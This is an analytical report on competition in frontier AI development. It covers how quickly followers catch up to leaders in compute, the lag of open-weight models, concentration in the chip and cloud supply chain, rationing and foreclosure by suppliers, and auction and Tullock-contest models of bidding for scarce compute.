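| Year | Leader's model | Follower's model | Cost of matching the leader's year-0 model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1 billion | $100 million | $1 billion |
| 1 | $3 billion | $300 million | $333 million |
| 2 | $9 billion | $900 million | $111 million |
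| 3 | $27 billion | $2.7 billion | $37 million |

The ratio between the two models stays at ten, and the delay before the follower matches each of the leader's models stays at log 10 ÷ log 3, or 2.1 years. Only the cost of reaching a fixed level of capability falls, so by year 3 a firm with $37 million can train what only the leader could afford at the start. On the ECI, where 10% more compute adds about 0.6 points, the tenfold difference would remain about 15 points.

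The delay depends on how fast each developer's budget grows. If both developers also quadruple their spending every year, each model has 12 times the effective compute of the one before, and the follower needs only 11 months to cover the same tenfold gap. But if the leader doubles its budget every year while the follower's stays flat, the delay grows from 2.1 years to 2.7 for the leader's next model and 3.4 for the one after. Pilz and colleagues think leaders have raised their spending faster than others. GPT-3 cost OpenAI about $4.6 million to train in 2020, and GPT-4 reportedly cost up to $100 million.

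The example also assumes that both developers are equally efficient, which favors the follower. Leaders can afford more researchers and tend to find improvements first, and some design their own chips. They also publish less than they used to. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture and data in 2019 but disclosed almost nothing about either for GPT-4 in 2023.

A ceiling on useful performance helps followers. Programs that read handwritten digits passed 99% accuracy in the early 2000s, so further spending gained the leader almost nothing while others kept catching up. General-purpose models have no single ceiling, but many of the tasks people give them have one.

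### Why estimates of the yearly saving disagree

Threefold a year is only one estimate of how fast the training compute needed to reach a given capability falls. *The Closing Window* (2026) gives a range of threefold to 60-fold, and *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives twofold to sixfold, based on a 2024 study. If budgets stay flat, a follower with a tenth of the leader's money would need more than three years to reach the leader's current capability if the rate is twofold, 15 months if it is sixfold and less than seven months if it is 60-fold.

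Part of the disagreement comes from thin data. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) tries two direct methods. The first looks for later models that reach a given level of capability with less compute, and the second measures how much models improve at a given amount of compute. The second method gave results from 0.1 to 1.6 units a year on the paper's own capability scale, with a median of around 0.4. Estimates from short intervals are especially unreliable. A fivefold saving between two models released a month apart, compounded over a year, becomes 5¹², or more than 200 million, and the paper warns against this kind of result.

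Another difficulty is that some improvements save more on large training runs than on small ones. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) argues, partly by extrapolation, that two such improvements could account for most of the progress in efficiency between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from older networks called LSTMs to transformers, the design behind today's language models. The other was the "Chinchilla" rule for balancing a model's size against its training data. If so, a single yearly rate, such as an earlier estimate of about 2.8-fold, is misleading, because efficiency improves faster for the leader than for the follower. If it tripled in a year for the leader and only doubled for the follower, a tenfold gap between them would become fifteenfold.

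*The Price of Progress* (2025) finds that the price of achieving a given score on science and mathematics tests falls five- to tenfold a year among the models that offer the best value. This is what customers pay to run a finished model, so it also reflects cheaper chips and the seller's margin. The paper uses the price of the whole test rather than the price per token because a reasoning model, which writes out long intermediate steps, can be cheap per token but expensive per answer. Falling prices help firms that build on other companies' models, but they are weak evidence of what it costs to train a rival model.

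### What followers can copy

A follower with a tenth of the leader's compute therefore needs some advantage that the leader does not share. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) looks for such an advantage.

A shortage of compute might push small laboratories to invent better methods. DeepSeek, another Chinese developer, devised several techniques that its rivals admired. But testing new methods takes compute, so richer laboratories can test more of them. They also pay more, with junior researchers earning around $350,000 a year at OpenAI and Anthropic, compared with $100,000 to $200,000 at DeepSeek.

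Copying a method is easier than inventing it, especially once someone has shown that it works. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, several laboratories released their own within months. Epoch AI estimates that one of these, DeepSeek's R1, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and guesses that o1 took ten times as many.

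Staff who change employers spread knowledge that papers leave out. In 2023, Pilz and colleagues thought such moves had become the main way that efficiency improvements spread. But researchers also move from followers to leaders, and leaders can study their followers' papers and open-weight models. Even a follower that learned everything on the day a leader released a model would need perhaps three months to train its own.

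Followers gain most from the leaders' own models. In distillation, a developer trains its model on text written by a stronger one. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of doing this with Claude, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion tokens. Distilling DeepSeek's R1 into smaller models took about 4 billion. The results depend on the size of the student model. A student with 32 billion parameters scored 73% on a mathematics competition where R1 scored 80%, but one with 1.5 billion scored only 29%. Distilled models may do better on popular tests than on other work. A leader can also stop the copying by keeping its strongest model to itself.

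Epoch AI's rough judgement is that distillation can make a follower's compute go several times further, which narrows a tenfold gap without closing it.

### The open-weight lag

Open-weight models can be used to test that judgement, since many come from developers with much less compute than the leaders. Epoch AI found that the best of them trailed the frontier by an average of four months on the ECI in the first five months of 2026, compared with three months from January 2023 to October 2025.

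For each day, the researchers took the best open-weight model then available and looked for the most recent date on which the overall leader had not been significantly better. They recalculated the scores many times from random samples of the benchmark results and counted the open model as having caught up if it beat the older leader in at least 5% of these trials. This test is lenient, and requiring the open model to have the higher score raises the lag to six months. The best open model trailed the leader by an average of 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), which is also closer to six months of progress than to four.

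The lag is consistent with copying making up part of the gap in compute. If effective compute grows 12-fold a year, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and no other help would be 11 months behind. A lag of four to six months corresponds to a 2.3- to 3.5-fold gap. Something would then be multiplying the follower's effective compute by about three or four, in line with Epoch AI's guess about distillation. This is a rough check, because the tenfold figure compares company budgets, and the gap in training compute between two models can be larger or smaller.

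Epoch AI thinks its estimate probably understates the true lag, because open-weight models tend to do worse on tests whose questions are private and leading developers do not always release their best models. Specialised tests show somewhat longer delays. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, tested GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that Zhipu AI released in June 2026. It performed like a leading model from four months earlier on narrow hacking tasks and from seven months earlier on longer exercises. The institute had previously measured gaps of six to ten months. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of six to seven months for the next version, GLM-5.3, on a similar range of skills. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model in this field when it came out, but significantly weaker than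 the strongest closed American models.

The lag also depends on which developers release their weights. Meta once championed open models but offered Muse Spark only as a service, and Alibaba has shown signs of moving the same way. If the best-funded open developers stop releasing weights, the measured lag could grow even if just as many companies remain near the frontier.

### Many firms in two countries

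AI development looks more crowded when developers are counted than when they are ranked. Akimitsu (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, calculates the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, for each stage of the AI supply chain, from minerals to models. Model makers are the least concentrated group, with an index of around 490 in 2025, equivalent to about 20 firms of equal size. American competition authorities consider a market highly concentrated when its index is above 1,800.

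When Akimitsu groups the same developers by country, the index rises from 2,977 in 2023 to 5,539 in 2026. Grouping alone can make the index this much higher than it is for individual developers. For example, ten firms that each make 5% of the models contribute 250 points to the index. If all ten are in one country, that country has a 50% share and contributes 2,500. In 2025 Chinese organisations released 79 of the 164 models counted and American ones released 68. Those two shares alone contribute about 4,000 points, however many firms each country has.

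The figure for 2026 is much less certain because it rests on only 23 models released by July. A split of 16, 6 and 1 among three countries gives exactly 5,539. If two of the 16 had come from the second country instead, the index would be about 4,930. Akimitsu marks the 2026 figure as provisional.

The low figure for firms also needs careful reading, because the index counts every model once. A little-used release from a small laboratory carries as much weight as GPT-5, and a developer that releases six models counts six times. The 164 models listed in one year must also include some that score well below the best. The index therefore shows that many organisations can build strong models, as the access effect predicts, but not how many can build the strongest.

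Akimitsu also measures usage with data from OpenRouter, a service that passes customers' requests to many models. The index there was 1,149 in July 2026, and every provider had less than a fifth of the traffic. Chinese developers together had about 66%. But OpenRouter's customers are unusual. Epoch AI points out that most people who use Claude probably don't reach it through OpenRouter. Shares of usage can also differ greatly from shares of spending, since a cheap model may process many tokens for little money.

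### Entries and exits

xAI, which had a top-three model within 17 months of its founding, is the best evidence that a newcomer can still reach the frontier. It got there by spending heavily on compute. Epoch AI's speculative estimates put the training of Grok 4, released in July 2025, at 5 × 10²⁶ operations, more than seven times the figure for GPT-5. Yet GPT-5 came out a month later and scored 150 on the ECI to Grok 4's 147.

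The company's later decision to rent Colossus 1 to Anthropic supports both sides of the argument. Investors should be more willing to back a newcomer if it could rent out its chips. But the deal also added a challenger's chips to the capacity of a developer already at the frontier, although SpaceXAI did not leave the field.

DeepSeek's V3.2 model, released in December 2025, used about a fifth as much training compute as the original GPT-4 and scored 146, compared with GPT-4's 126. It also came within about a point of Grok 4's score five months after Grok 4's release, using less than 1% of the compute. Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size, so the comparison overstates DeepSeek's efficiency, but it still shows how little compute a capable follower may need to nearly catch up.

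Other developers gave up, and larger companies absorbed three of them in 2024. One of the three, Inflection, had released its first model in June 2023, three months after GPT-4, using perhaps a twentieth of GPT-4's compute. All three were trying to build general models without a parent company's income, so their departures fit the scale argument. Newcomers replaced them, but most only reached a level of capability that the leaders had already passed.

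### Catching up and leading

A firm that can build a good model may still be unable to sell it. In *Is market power in AI inevitable?*, Gans presents Claude's summary of his own survey of the subject. The summary divides AI into markets for training data (the examples a model learns from), input data (the facts it needs about the case at hand) and predictions (what the customer buys). An incumbent can be strong in one of these markets and weak in another.

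A newcomer can make up for poor training data with data from its users, but to get those users it needs input data and a way to reach customers. Chatbot users type in most of the input data themselves, so a rival chatbot can easily compete. But an assistant that must read a company's email and calendar needs permission from whoever runs those systems. If the incumbent has built a weaker assistant into them, many customers will never try the newcomer's better one. According to Gans's summary, rules on sharing and moving data could help newcomers, but heavy-handed rules could discourage innovation.

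*Promoting AI Innovation Through Competition* (Corrigan, 2025) argues that incumbents' control of computing, data, models and distribution lets them choose which newcomers succeed. But it also cites research showing that large firms get less innovation from each dollar of research and prefer to improve what they already sell. Newcomers have more reason to try a different approach, and if that approach needs less compute, the leaders' spending does less to protect the leaders from competition.

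Even with fair access to customers, a follower offers what the leader offered some months ago. Whether that is enough depends on the task. Once models can sort customer complaints reliably, most buyers will choose the cheapest one that can. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI models, says open-weight models save buyers an enormous amount at that point. But it expects the best closed models to keep opening up more valuable tasks, leaving the others in "perpetual catch-up". Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, say that nobody did economically valuable work with DeepSeek's R1, despite the attention it received in January 2025. But they consider GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, from the summer of 2026, capable of many of the coding and agent tasks that made Anthropic's revenue grow.

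Pilz and colleagues expect the largest investors to be the only ones with a new capability until efficiency gains let others reach it. On the 2026 figures, that period might last four to seven months. In most markets a leader can charge high prices for that long, but it must earn back the cost of training before followers drive prices down. The sooner followers catch up, the harder it is for anyone to fund the next advance from profits. Where a small advantage decides the whole result, as in trading or litigation, a follower may earn almost nothing until it catches up, even if the delay is short.

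## The case that chip and cloud suppliers decide who gets compute

During a shortage, a developer with enough money may not be able to get the compute it wants, although the arguments about scale and catching up both assume that it can. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of their compute from companies that mostly buy chips from a few designers, who rely on even fewer manufacturers. If these suppliers can choose their customers, a laboratory with good researchers and willing investors could still fall behind because it can't get enough chips.

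### From lithography to cloud

Chip production is far more concentrated at each stage than the market for AI models. The table covers the supply chain from the machines that print circuits to the cloud companies that rent out finished chips. Most of the figures come from Akimitsu, but TSMC's share of fabrication is an estimate by Epoch AI.

| Stage | What it supplies | Largest share | HHI |
|---|---|---|---|
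| Lithography | Machines that print the finest circuits with extreme-ultraviolet light | ASML, 100% | about 10,000 |
| Leading-edge fabrication | Logic chips, which do the calculations | TSMC, about 90% | at least 8,100 |
| Advanced packaging | Assembly of logic and memory into one unit | TSMC, 90% | 8,100 |
| High-bandwidth memory (HBM) | Fast memory placed beside the logic | Largest of three firms, about 57% | 4,174 |
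| Accelerators | Finished AI chips | Nvidia, 86% | at least 7,400 |
| Cloud | Rented computing | Three largest firms together, 63% | 1,410 |

The two "at least" values are the squares of the largest shares, which are the lowest values the index could take. The cloud figure is an imperfect stand-in because it measures revenue from all cloud services, not just AI. Nvidia's 86% probably refers to revenue or to chips sold on the open market. Epoch AI's ownership estimates put Google's TPUs at nearly a fifth of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, so Nvidia's share of all compute must have been lower than 86%.

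A high index doesn't show that a supplier decides who gets compute. ASML's monopoly limits how many advanced chips the world can make, but ASML sells to chipmakers and has no say in whether OpenAI or Anthropic gets the chips. TSMC and the memory makers choose among chip designers, Nvidia among clouds and a few developers, and clouds among developers. If every seller took the highest bid, developers' budgets would still decide who gets compute. Suppliers independently influence the outcome only if they hold prices down and pick their customers, or if they gain by keeping compute from a rival.

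### How a memory shortage becomes a quota

Memory was probably the tightest limit on the output of AI chips in 2026. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026) tracks how much of each component goes to the four leading American designers, Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon. In late 2024 and early 2025 the limit was CoWoS, TSMC's method of packaging logic and memory together. The four designers used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS capacity. As TSMC added more, memory ran short instead, partly because newer chips need so much of it. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes, about twice as much as its H200. Epoch AI reports that all three memory makers had effectively sold out and that the shortage should last through 2027.

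The supply of advanced logic limited AI chip production less than the supply of memory and packaging did. Epoch AI estimates that the four designers consumed over 90% of the world's packaging capacity and high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in 2025, but only about 12% of its advanced logic. Phones, personal computers and networking equipment used most of the rest, so AI chip designers could get more logic by outbidding other buyers. They could not do the same for HBM or packaging, because almost no one else was using them.

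Supply at the other two stages, packaging and logic, was nearly as tight as memory in 2026. *Cortex Advisory Research Note #3*, from the industry newsletter techsoda, cites a forecast that the packaging shortfall would narrow from about 20% to 10% during the year. But in October TSMC was reportedly considering raising packaging prices by up to 20%, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly weighs 20% CoWoS price increase*, and the wait for new equipment had grown to as long as eight months. Logic supply was tightening too. *TSMC says AI demand affecting supply* (Wang, 2026) reports that TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, acknowledged in June that customers wanted more than the company could supply.

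Every AI chip needs all three components, so the scarcest one sets the number of finished chips:

output = the smallest of (logic ÷ logic per chip), (memory ÷ memory per chip) and (packaging ÷ packaging per chip)

Suppose a chip designer has enough logic for 1.3 million chips, packaging for 1.1 million and memory for 1 million. It can make only 1 million chips, and buying more logic or packaging would not increase that number. More memory alone would increase it by at most 10%, because packaging would then be the limit. If customers have ordered 1.25 million chips, they receive 80% of their orders on average. But the designer might fill its largest customer's order of 500,000 in full. The other customers would then share the remaining 500,000 chips against orders for 750,000, and each would get two-thirds of its order.

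Before chip and cloud suppliers allocate compute, memory makers divide their output among chip designers. Nvidia's share of the world's high-bandwidth memory (HBM) rose from about 45% at the start of 2024 to over 75% at the end of 2025. A developer that avoids Nvidia by renting Google's TPUs still depends on how much memory Google can get.

Chip designers have a strong reason to pay whatever memory costs. Akimitsu points out that a rise in an input's price raises a product's cost only in proportion to the input's share of that cost. Memory accounted for about two-thirds of the four designers' spending on components by the end of 2025, but Nvidia keeps about 75 cents of each dollar of sales after production costs. If memory makes up a typical share of Nvidia's component spending, it represents at most a sixth of the selling price. A 10% increase in the price of memory would then add less than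 2% to the price of a chip, while a designer that can't get the memory loses the whole sale. This helps explain why large customers reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix, one of the three memory makers, and even for its lithography machines.

Nvidia has also been securing future supply. Its commitments to buy components and manufacturing capacity rose from $119 billion in April 2026 to $279 billion in July and $390 billion in October. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* attributes the latest increase mainly to multi-year purchases of memory. Nvidia expects to take $203 billion of the total in its next financial year. The four designers together spent about $52 billion on chip components in 2025, although Nvidia's commitments may cover more than those components. These long contracts protect Nvidia's customers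 from shortages but can leave less memory for the designers of competing chips.

### Choosing customers when prices are too low

A seller rations when it charges less than the market-clearing price, at which customers would want exactly as much as it can supply. In the example above, suppose the designer charges $40,000 a chip and customers would want only 1 million chips at $50,000. By staying at $40,000, the designer gives up $10 billion. A customer allotted 100,000 chips saves $1 billion relative to the higher price, and the designer decides who gets that saving.

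TSMC and Nvidia have both held prices down while demand exceeded supply. In June, TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told shareholders that meeting demand would take a long time but that he would keep prices stable (Morales, 2026, *TSMC CEO C.C. Wei says, ‘It will be a long time’*). Nvidia's finance chief, Colette Kress, said in November that the company was absorbing higher costs to honour the prices on existing orders. Nvidia expected its gross margin, the share of revenue left after production costs, to fall from 74.8% to between 71% and 72% before new prices took effect.

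A company might do this to keep its customers' trust, or to avoid giving them another reason to design their own chips. Prices also take time to change when customers order far ahead. Both companies may ration less in future. Nvidia planned to raise prices in its next financial year, and TSMC was reportedly considering charging a premium to customers that wanted more than their original allotments. TSMC would still set each customer's initial quota, but it would sell the rest to customers willing to pay the premium.

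A supplier may favour customers that make large prepayments, because these help it expand and reduce its risk. The offers to SK Hynix were of this kind, and Kress said Nvidia might prepay its own suppliers. A supplier may also favour firms it owns shares in, since it gains if they succeed. Or it may supply many smaller buyers to avoid depending on a few large ones, which can demand discounts and develop their own chips.

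Nvidia's conduct is consistent with the last two motives. In July 2026 it held $99 billion of equity investments and had committed another $25 billion. It had also introduced an arrangement in which smaller AI cloud companies buy its equipment and Nvidia promises to rent capacity from them, typically for six years. These promises totalled $36 billion, and the cloud companies can take the capacity back if another customer offers better terms. Nvidia said the arrangement would widen access to its equipment, and that it expected its large cloud customers to arrange their own land and power.

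Nvidia's sales have shifted in the same direction. In the quarter ending in October 2026, sales to its "hyperscale" customers grew by 71% from a year earlier to $60.1 billion. Sales to AI clouds, industrial companies and other enterprises grew by 195% to $47.5 billion, so the hyperscale share of data-centre revenue fell from 69% to 56%. But chips sold to AI clouds may still run the hyperscale customers' work. AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, noted in 2025 that CoreWeave, one such cloud, depended almost entirely on Microsoft and similar customers.

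Nvidia's figures on individual customers have a similar problem. Libnanews' *Nvidia*, an article about the company's November accounts, reports that three direct customers provided 14%, 11% and 11% of quarterly revenue. A direct customer may be a firm that assembles servers for several clouds, so the 36% total may not be the share of the three largest users. We also can't tell whether Nvidia favours anyone without comparing what each customer ordered with what it received. Sales could have shifted toward smaller clouds because Nvidia preferred them, because their demand grew faster, or because Nvidia's financing let them buy chips they couldn't otherwise afford.

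Cloud providers can also ration compute. Vipra and Myers West's *Computational Power and AI* (2023) describes reports that Microsoft was rationing access to its hardware and had considered sharing AI servers with Oracle to ease a shortage. Microsoft also listed the availability of AI chips as a risk in its annual report.

### When a cloud company gains by refusing a rival

Foreclosure means denying a competitor an input it needs, or giving it worse access to that input. Google, Amazon and Microsoft all rent out compute and build their own models, so each could in principle weaken a rival by refusing to rent to it. Each could also do this less obviously, by delivering the rival's chips late, offering it older ones or charging it more.

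Refusing a tenant costs a cloud company the profit on the lease. In return, the cloud gains only from customers who leave the tenant and choose the cloud's own model. The refusal pays if

lost sales × share moving to the cloud's model × profit margin > lost profit on the lease + lost income from any stake in the tenant

Suppose a developer with $20 billion in annual revenue rents computing power from a cloud company, which makes $3 billion in profit on the lease. If the cloud company ends the lease, the developer replaces most of the compute elsewhere but loses 30% of its sales, or $6 billion. A quarter of those lost sales go to the cloud company's own model, and the company keeps 40% of that revenue as profit, a gain of $0.6 billion. The table compares this gain with the cost of ending the lease in three situations.

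| Situation | Cost of refusing | Gain | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The chips stand idle | $3.0 billion | $0.6 billion | No |
| Another tenant takes them and pays nearly as much | $0.3 billion | $0.6 billion | Yes |
| Another tenant takes them, but the cloud was receiving a fifth of the developer's revenue | $1.5 billion | $0.6 billion | No |

A chip shortage makes foreclosure more attractive to a cloud provider because the developer would find it harder to get chips elsewhere, and the provider could replace the lost customer more easily. A provider that receives a share of the developer's revenue has less reason to foreclose, because it loses money when the developer loses sales. In 2025, AI Now reported that Microsoft was entitled to 20% of OpenAI's revenue, which gave it a reason to keep OpenAI supplied even while building competing products. A provider with power over a developer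 may also prefer to raise its prices, which could earn it as much as driving the developer away, with less risk of a competition case.

A cloud provider that also develops AI might accept a loss now by denying compute to rival developers if it expects larger profits later. It has more reason to do so if it thinks only one or two developers will survive and wants to be among them. The argument that providers will shut out rivals is therefore strongest if the market is likely to end up with so few developers, which remains uncertain.

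### What competition authorities have found

Official studies have more often described conditions that could let companies shut out rivals than documented cases of it. OECD staff, who advise mostly wealthy countries on economic policy, find that each stage of the compute supply chain has few suppliers and that demand often exceeds supply. They also find that more companies are operating at several stages and more own shares in one another. The OECD is concerned, among other things, about bundled products that disadvantage competitors, and about partnerships and hiring deals too small to require merger review. It recommends that authorities check whether partnerships between companies at different stages shut out rivals. It reports that its members have taken little enforcement action so far, though some investigations are under way.

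In January 2025 the US Federal Trade Commission published a study of partnerships between cloud companies and AI developers, including their effect on access to computing power. AI Now cites it when describing how cloud companies recover their investments in developers. The developer spends money on the cloud company's services, and the cloud company may also receive part of the developer's revenue. Such a deal can give a developer compute it could not otherwise afford, but it also ties the developer to one supplier. Britain's Competition and Markets Authority focused on AI models in its 2023 review and, according to Akimitsu, considered compute only as a barrier to entering the market for them.

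Akimitsu thinks these authorities have focused on the least concentrated part of the supply chain. The most concentrated stages are largely under foreign or state control, so he thinks competition law can't reach them and governments must rely on export controls and industrial policy. But cloud providers deal directly with developers and build competing models, so they may have more reason to discriminate than ASML or TSMC, even though their market is less concentrated.

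AI Now argues that the large cloud providers gain whether or not compute stays scarce. In a shortage they control the limited supply, and if models become more efficient, they can serve more customers at a lower cost. This holds only if demand grows fast enough to fill their data centres. The argument is also about profits, and a cloud provider can profit from AI without deciding which developer succeeds. AI Now's evidence on distribution is more relevant to that question, since Microsoft and Google can place their own models in office software and search.

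### Competition for tenants and custom chips

Developers are also valuable customers, and suppliers compete for them. Microsoft was once OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider, but by 2025 OpenAI could use others. Google and SpaceX rent compute to Anthropic although both build competing models. In August 2026 Nvidia agreed, subject to conditions, to guarantee up to $105 billion of payments connected with an Ohio campus that will serve OpenAI and use only Nvidia's chips. A supplier that could dictate terms would have less reason to take on such a risk. However, Nvidia can also use guarantees like this to choose which developers it supports financially.

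Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips give developers such as Anthropic an alternative to Nvidia. A developer that stays with Nvidia may also get better terms if it can credibly threaten to leave. Google and Amazon avoid paying Nvidia's margin on the chips they design, though they still pay for design and manufacturing. When an analyst asked in November whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to protect its market share from custom chips, Kress largely avoided the question, according to Tom's Hardware. Nvidia's plan to raise prices suggests it did not expect custom chips to cost it many sales the following year.

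Custom chips reduce dependence on Nvidia but not on TSMC or the memory makers. They also leave a developer renting from Google or Amazon, which have more to gain from foreclosure than Nvidia because they sell competing models. A developer is safest if it can run its work on several makes of chip and rent them from several companies. Moving work between chips and suppliers takes engineers, whom a large laboratory can spare more easily than a new one can.

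Some developers may be unable to use more chips even if suppliers offer them. Nvidia says that AI clouds and model makers often lack the credit to finance large data centres, and that shortages of land and power could delay its customers. Akimitsu reports that a new American power plant typically waits about five years for permission to connect to the grid. Where power is the tightest limit, the owners of sites with electricity have some of the influence this argument attributes to chip suppliers.

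The suppliers' power to choose customers should weaken as production catches up with demand. Observer's *Chipmaking Titan C.C. Wei Eyes Texas as TSMC’s A.I. Demand Surges* (2026) reports that TSMC had nearly 20 factories and packaging plants in development in October 2026. Tom's Hardware reported industry estimates that TSMC's monthly packaging capacity would rise from 106,000 wafers to 227,000 in 2027. But if memory remains scarce through that year, much of the new packaging capacity could go unused until more memory is available.

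## Models of developers bidding for scarce compute

A supplier that charges less than its customers would pay has to choose among them. If chips went to the highest bidders instead, the richest developer would get most of them in only some economic models of bidding. A developer's bid depends on what it can earn with the compute and, in some models, on what it would lose if a rival got it. The predicted outcomes range from equal shares to one large buyer that leaves chips idle.

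### One price for a fixed supply

Suppose a year's supply is a million chips, all sold at the market-clearing price. If developers together spend $40 billion, the price is $40,000 a chip, and a developer that spends $10 billion gets a quarter of the chips. Each buyer's share of compute equals its share of spending. If all developers doubled their budgets, the price would double and each would get the same number of chips as before.

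Now suppose that a developer's profit is proportional to its share of compute. Developer 1 would earn *V*₁ if it had all the compute. It spends *x*₁, its only rival spends *x*₂, and its net gain is

*V*₁ × *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂) − *x*₁

Economists call this a Tullock contest, after Gordon Tullock, who introduced it in 1980. In his version, each contestant buys a chance of winning one prize, as in a lottery, but the formula is the same if "share" means a fraction of the chips. *The Complexity of Tullock Contests* (He, Yao and colleagues, 2024) notes that researchers use the lottery form to model Bitcoin mining, where computers race to solve a puzzle for a reward.

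Each developer raises its spending until the last dollar brings back exactly one dollar:

*V*₁ × *x*₂/(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = 1 and *V*₂ × *x*₁/(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² = 1

Together these give *x*₁/*x*₂ = *V*₁/*V*₂, so developer 1's share is *V*₁/(*V*₁ + *V*₂). Total spending is *V*₁*V*₂/(*V*₁ + *V*₂). If *V*₁ is $10 billion and *V*₂ is $5 billion, developer 1 spends $2.22 billion and gets two-thirds of the compute, while developer 2 spends $1.11 billion and gets one-third. After paying for chips, developer 1 is left with $4.44 billion and developer 2 with $0.56 billion.

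Developer 1 could buy nearly all the compute, but it would lose money because its own spending drives up the price of every chip it buys. To get 90% of it against the same rival, Developer 1 would have to spend $10 billion on compute worth $9 billion.

With more than two bidders, each one's share is 1 minus the ratio of total spending to its own *V*. A developer whose *V* is below total spending buys nothing. In the example, the total is $3.33 billion, so a third developer with a *V* of $3 billion would stay out. One with a *V* of $5 billion would enter, and the shares would become 60%, 20% and 20%. Most of the newcomer's compute would otherwise have gone to the weaker developer. Total spending would rise to $4 billion, which gives chip sellers a reason to help more buyers enter the market.

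At the end of 2025, OpenAI had about 28% of the five frontier developers' combined compute and SpaceXAI had 10%. If those shares came from a contest of this kind, the same formula implies that OpenAI valued compute only 26% more than SpaceXAI did. Small differences in value can therefore produce large differences in compute when there are several bidders. Research cited by He and colleagues finds a natural tendency toward oligopoly in Bitcoin mining, where the same arithmetic applies.

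The 26% figure depends on strong assumptions. The five developers bought or rented compute at different times and prices, and bid against many other users. The calculation also assumes that a developer's tenth chip is worth as much to it as its millionth. If returns diminish, a larger difference in value is needed to explain the same gap.

### How decisive a lead in compute is

Profit need not rise in proportion to compute. The general Tullock contest therefore adds an exponent, *r*, and gives developer 1 a share of the profits equal to

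*x*₁ʳ/(*x*₁ʳ + *x*₂ʳ)

This has the same form as the earlier example of Sutton's theory, with *r* in place of *a*. When *r* is high, a small lead in compute produces a large lead in profits. A developer with 10% more compute than its only rival takes 52% of the profits if *r* is 1, 62% if it is 5 and 87% if it is 20.

The table returns to the two developers with values of $10 billion and $5 billion.

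| Exponent *r* | Developer 1's share of compute | Developer 1's share of profits | Total spending | Developer 2's net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67% | 59% | $1.82 billion | $1.46 billion |
| 1 | 67% | 67% | $3.33 billion | $0.56 billion |
| 1.25 | 67% | 70% | $3.91 billion | $0.18 billion |
| 1.5 | No stable level | No stable level | No stable level | No stable level |

With two bidders, a more decisive contest makes both spend more but doesn't change how they divide the compute. Eventually the weaker bidder can no longer cover its costs, which in this example happens when *r* is about 1.4. Beyond that point developer 2 would rather spend nothing, but then developer 1 would cut its own spending almost to nothing and developer 2 would come back, so their spending doesn't settle. Two equal developers can have stable spending up to an *r* of 2. He and colleagues show that with very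 many unequal bidders whose exponents are between 1 and 2, it can be computationally impractical even to determine whether a stable set of budgets exists, though this isn't a problem with only a handful of developers.

As *r* grows without limit, the contest becomes an all-pay auction, in which the highest bidder takes the whole prize and the losers still pay their bids. Each developer then has to make its bid unpredictable. Developer 1 picks any amount from zero to $5 billion with equal likelihood. Developer 2 bids nothing half the time and otherwise picks from the same range in the same way. Developer 1 wins three times out of four. After paying their bids, developer 1 gains $5 billion on average and developer 2 breaks even. They spend an average of $2.5 billion and $1.25 billion respectively, the same two-to-one ratio as before, but in any single round the weaker developer may end up with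 more compute.

The earlier rough estimate that a 10% lead in compute raises revenue by about 4% corresponds to an *r* of 0.4. A developer with twice its rival's compute would earn only 57% of their combined revenue. Where customers readily switch to a slightly better model, *r* could be far higher.

### Paying to keep a rival out

A dominant developer may also buy compute just to keep it from others. Richard Gilbert and David Newbery made this argument about monopolists in general in 1982, and *Auctions of Licences and Market Structure* (Rodriguez, 1997) restates it. Competition usually lowers an industry's total profit, so a monopolist loses more from a newcomer's arrival than the newcomer gains.

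Suppose one developer sells the only frontier model and earns 100. A rival could enter if it won a large block of compute, and each would then earn 35. The rival will therefore bid up to 35. The incumbent would lose 65 if the rival entered, so it will bid up to 65. It wins the compute for slightly over 35, even if it has no use for the chips, and keeps nearly 65. In this model, the incumbent holds all the compute, however good the newcomer's researchers are.

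This result depends on two firms earning less together than one does alone. If the newcomer's model appealed to different customers, each firm might earn 55. The newcomer would then bid up to 55, and the incumbent would bid only up to 45. A developer whose model attracts different customers is therefore harder to shut out than an imitator.

The argument also fails when there are several incumbents. Suppose two developers earn 35 each, and a third entering would reduce each developer's profit to 20. The newcomer will bid up to 20, but each incumbent would pay only 15 to keep it out. Together the incumbents would lose 30, so they could outbid the newcomer by sharing the cost, but each would rather the other paid. Rodriguez finds that, when several incumbents face a series of auctions, newcomers win every one. With five frontier developers holding fairly similar amounts of compute, pre-emption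 is a weak explanation for the present distribution. It would matter more if economies of scale had already left only one developer.

### Compute that arrives in instalments

Chip suppliers deliver new chips every quarter, so a monopolist would have to outbid newcomers repeatedly. Krishna (1993), in *Auctions with Endogenous Valuations*, shows that repeated sales can prevent a monopolist from keeping newcomers out, because blocking one changes the cost of blocking the next. The monopolist may even block entry only at the last sale. Whether the monopoly lasts depends on when capacity arrives, how much of it arrives early, how long the buying continues relative to the life of the industry, and how heavily firms discount future profits.

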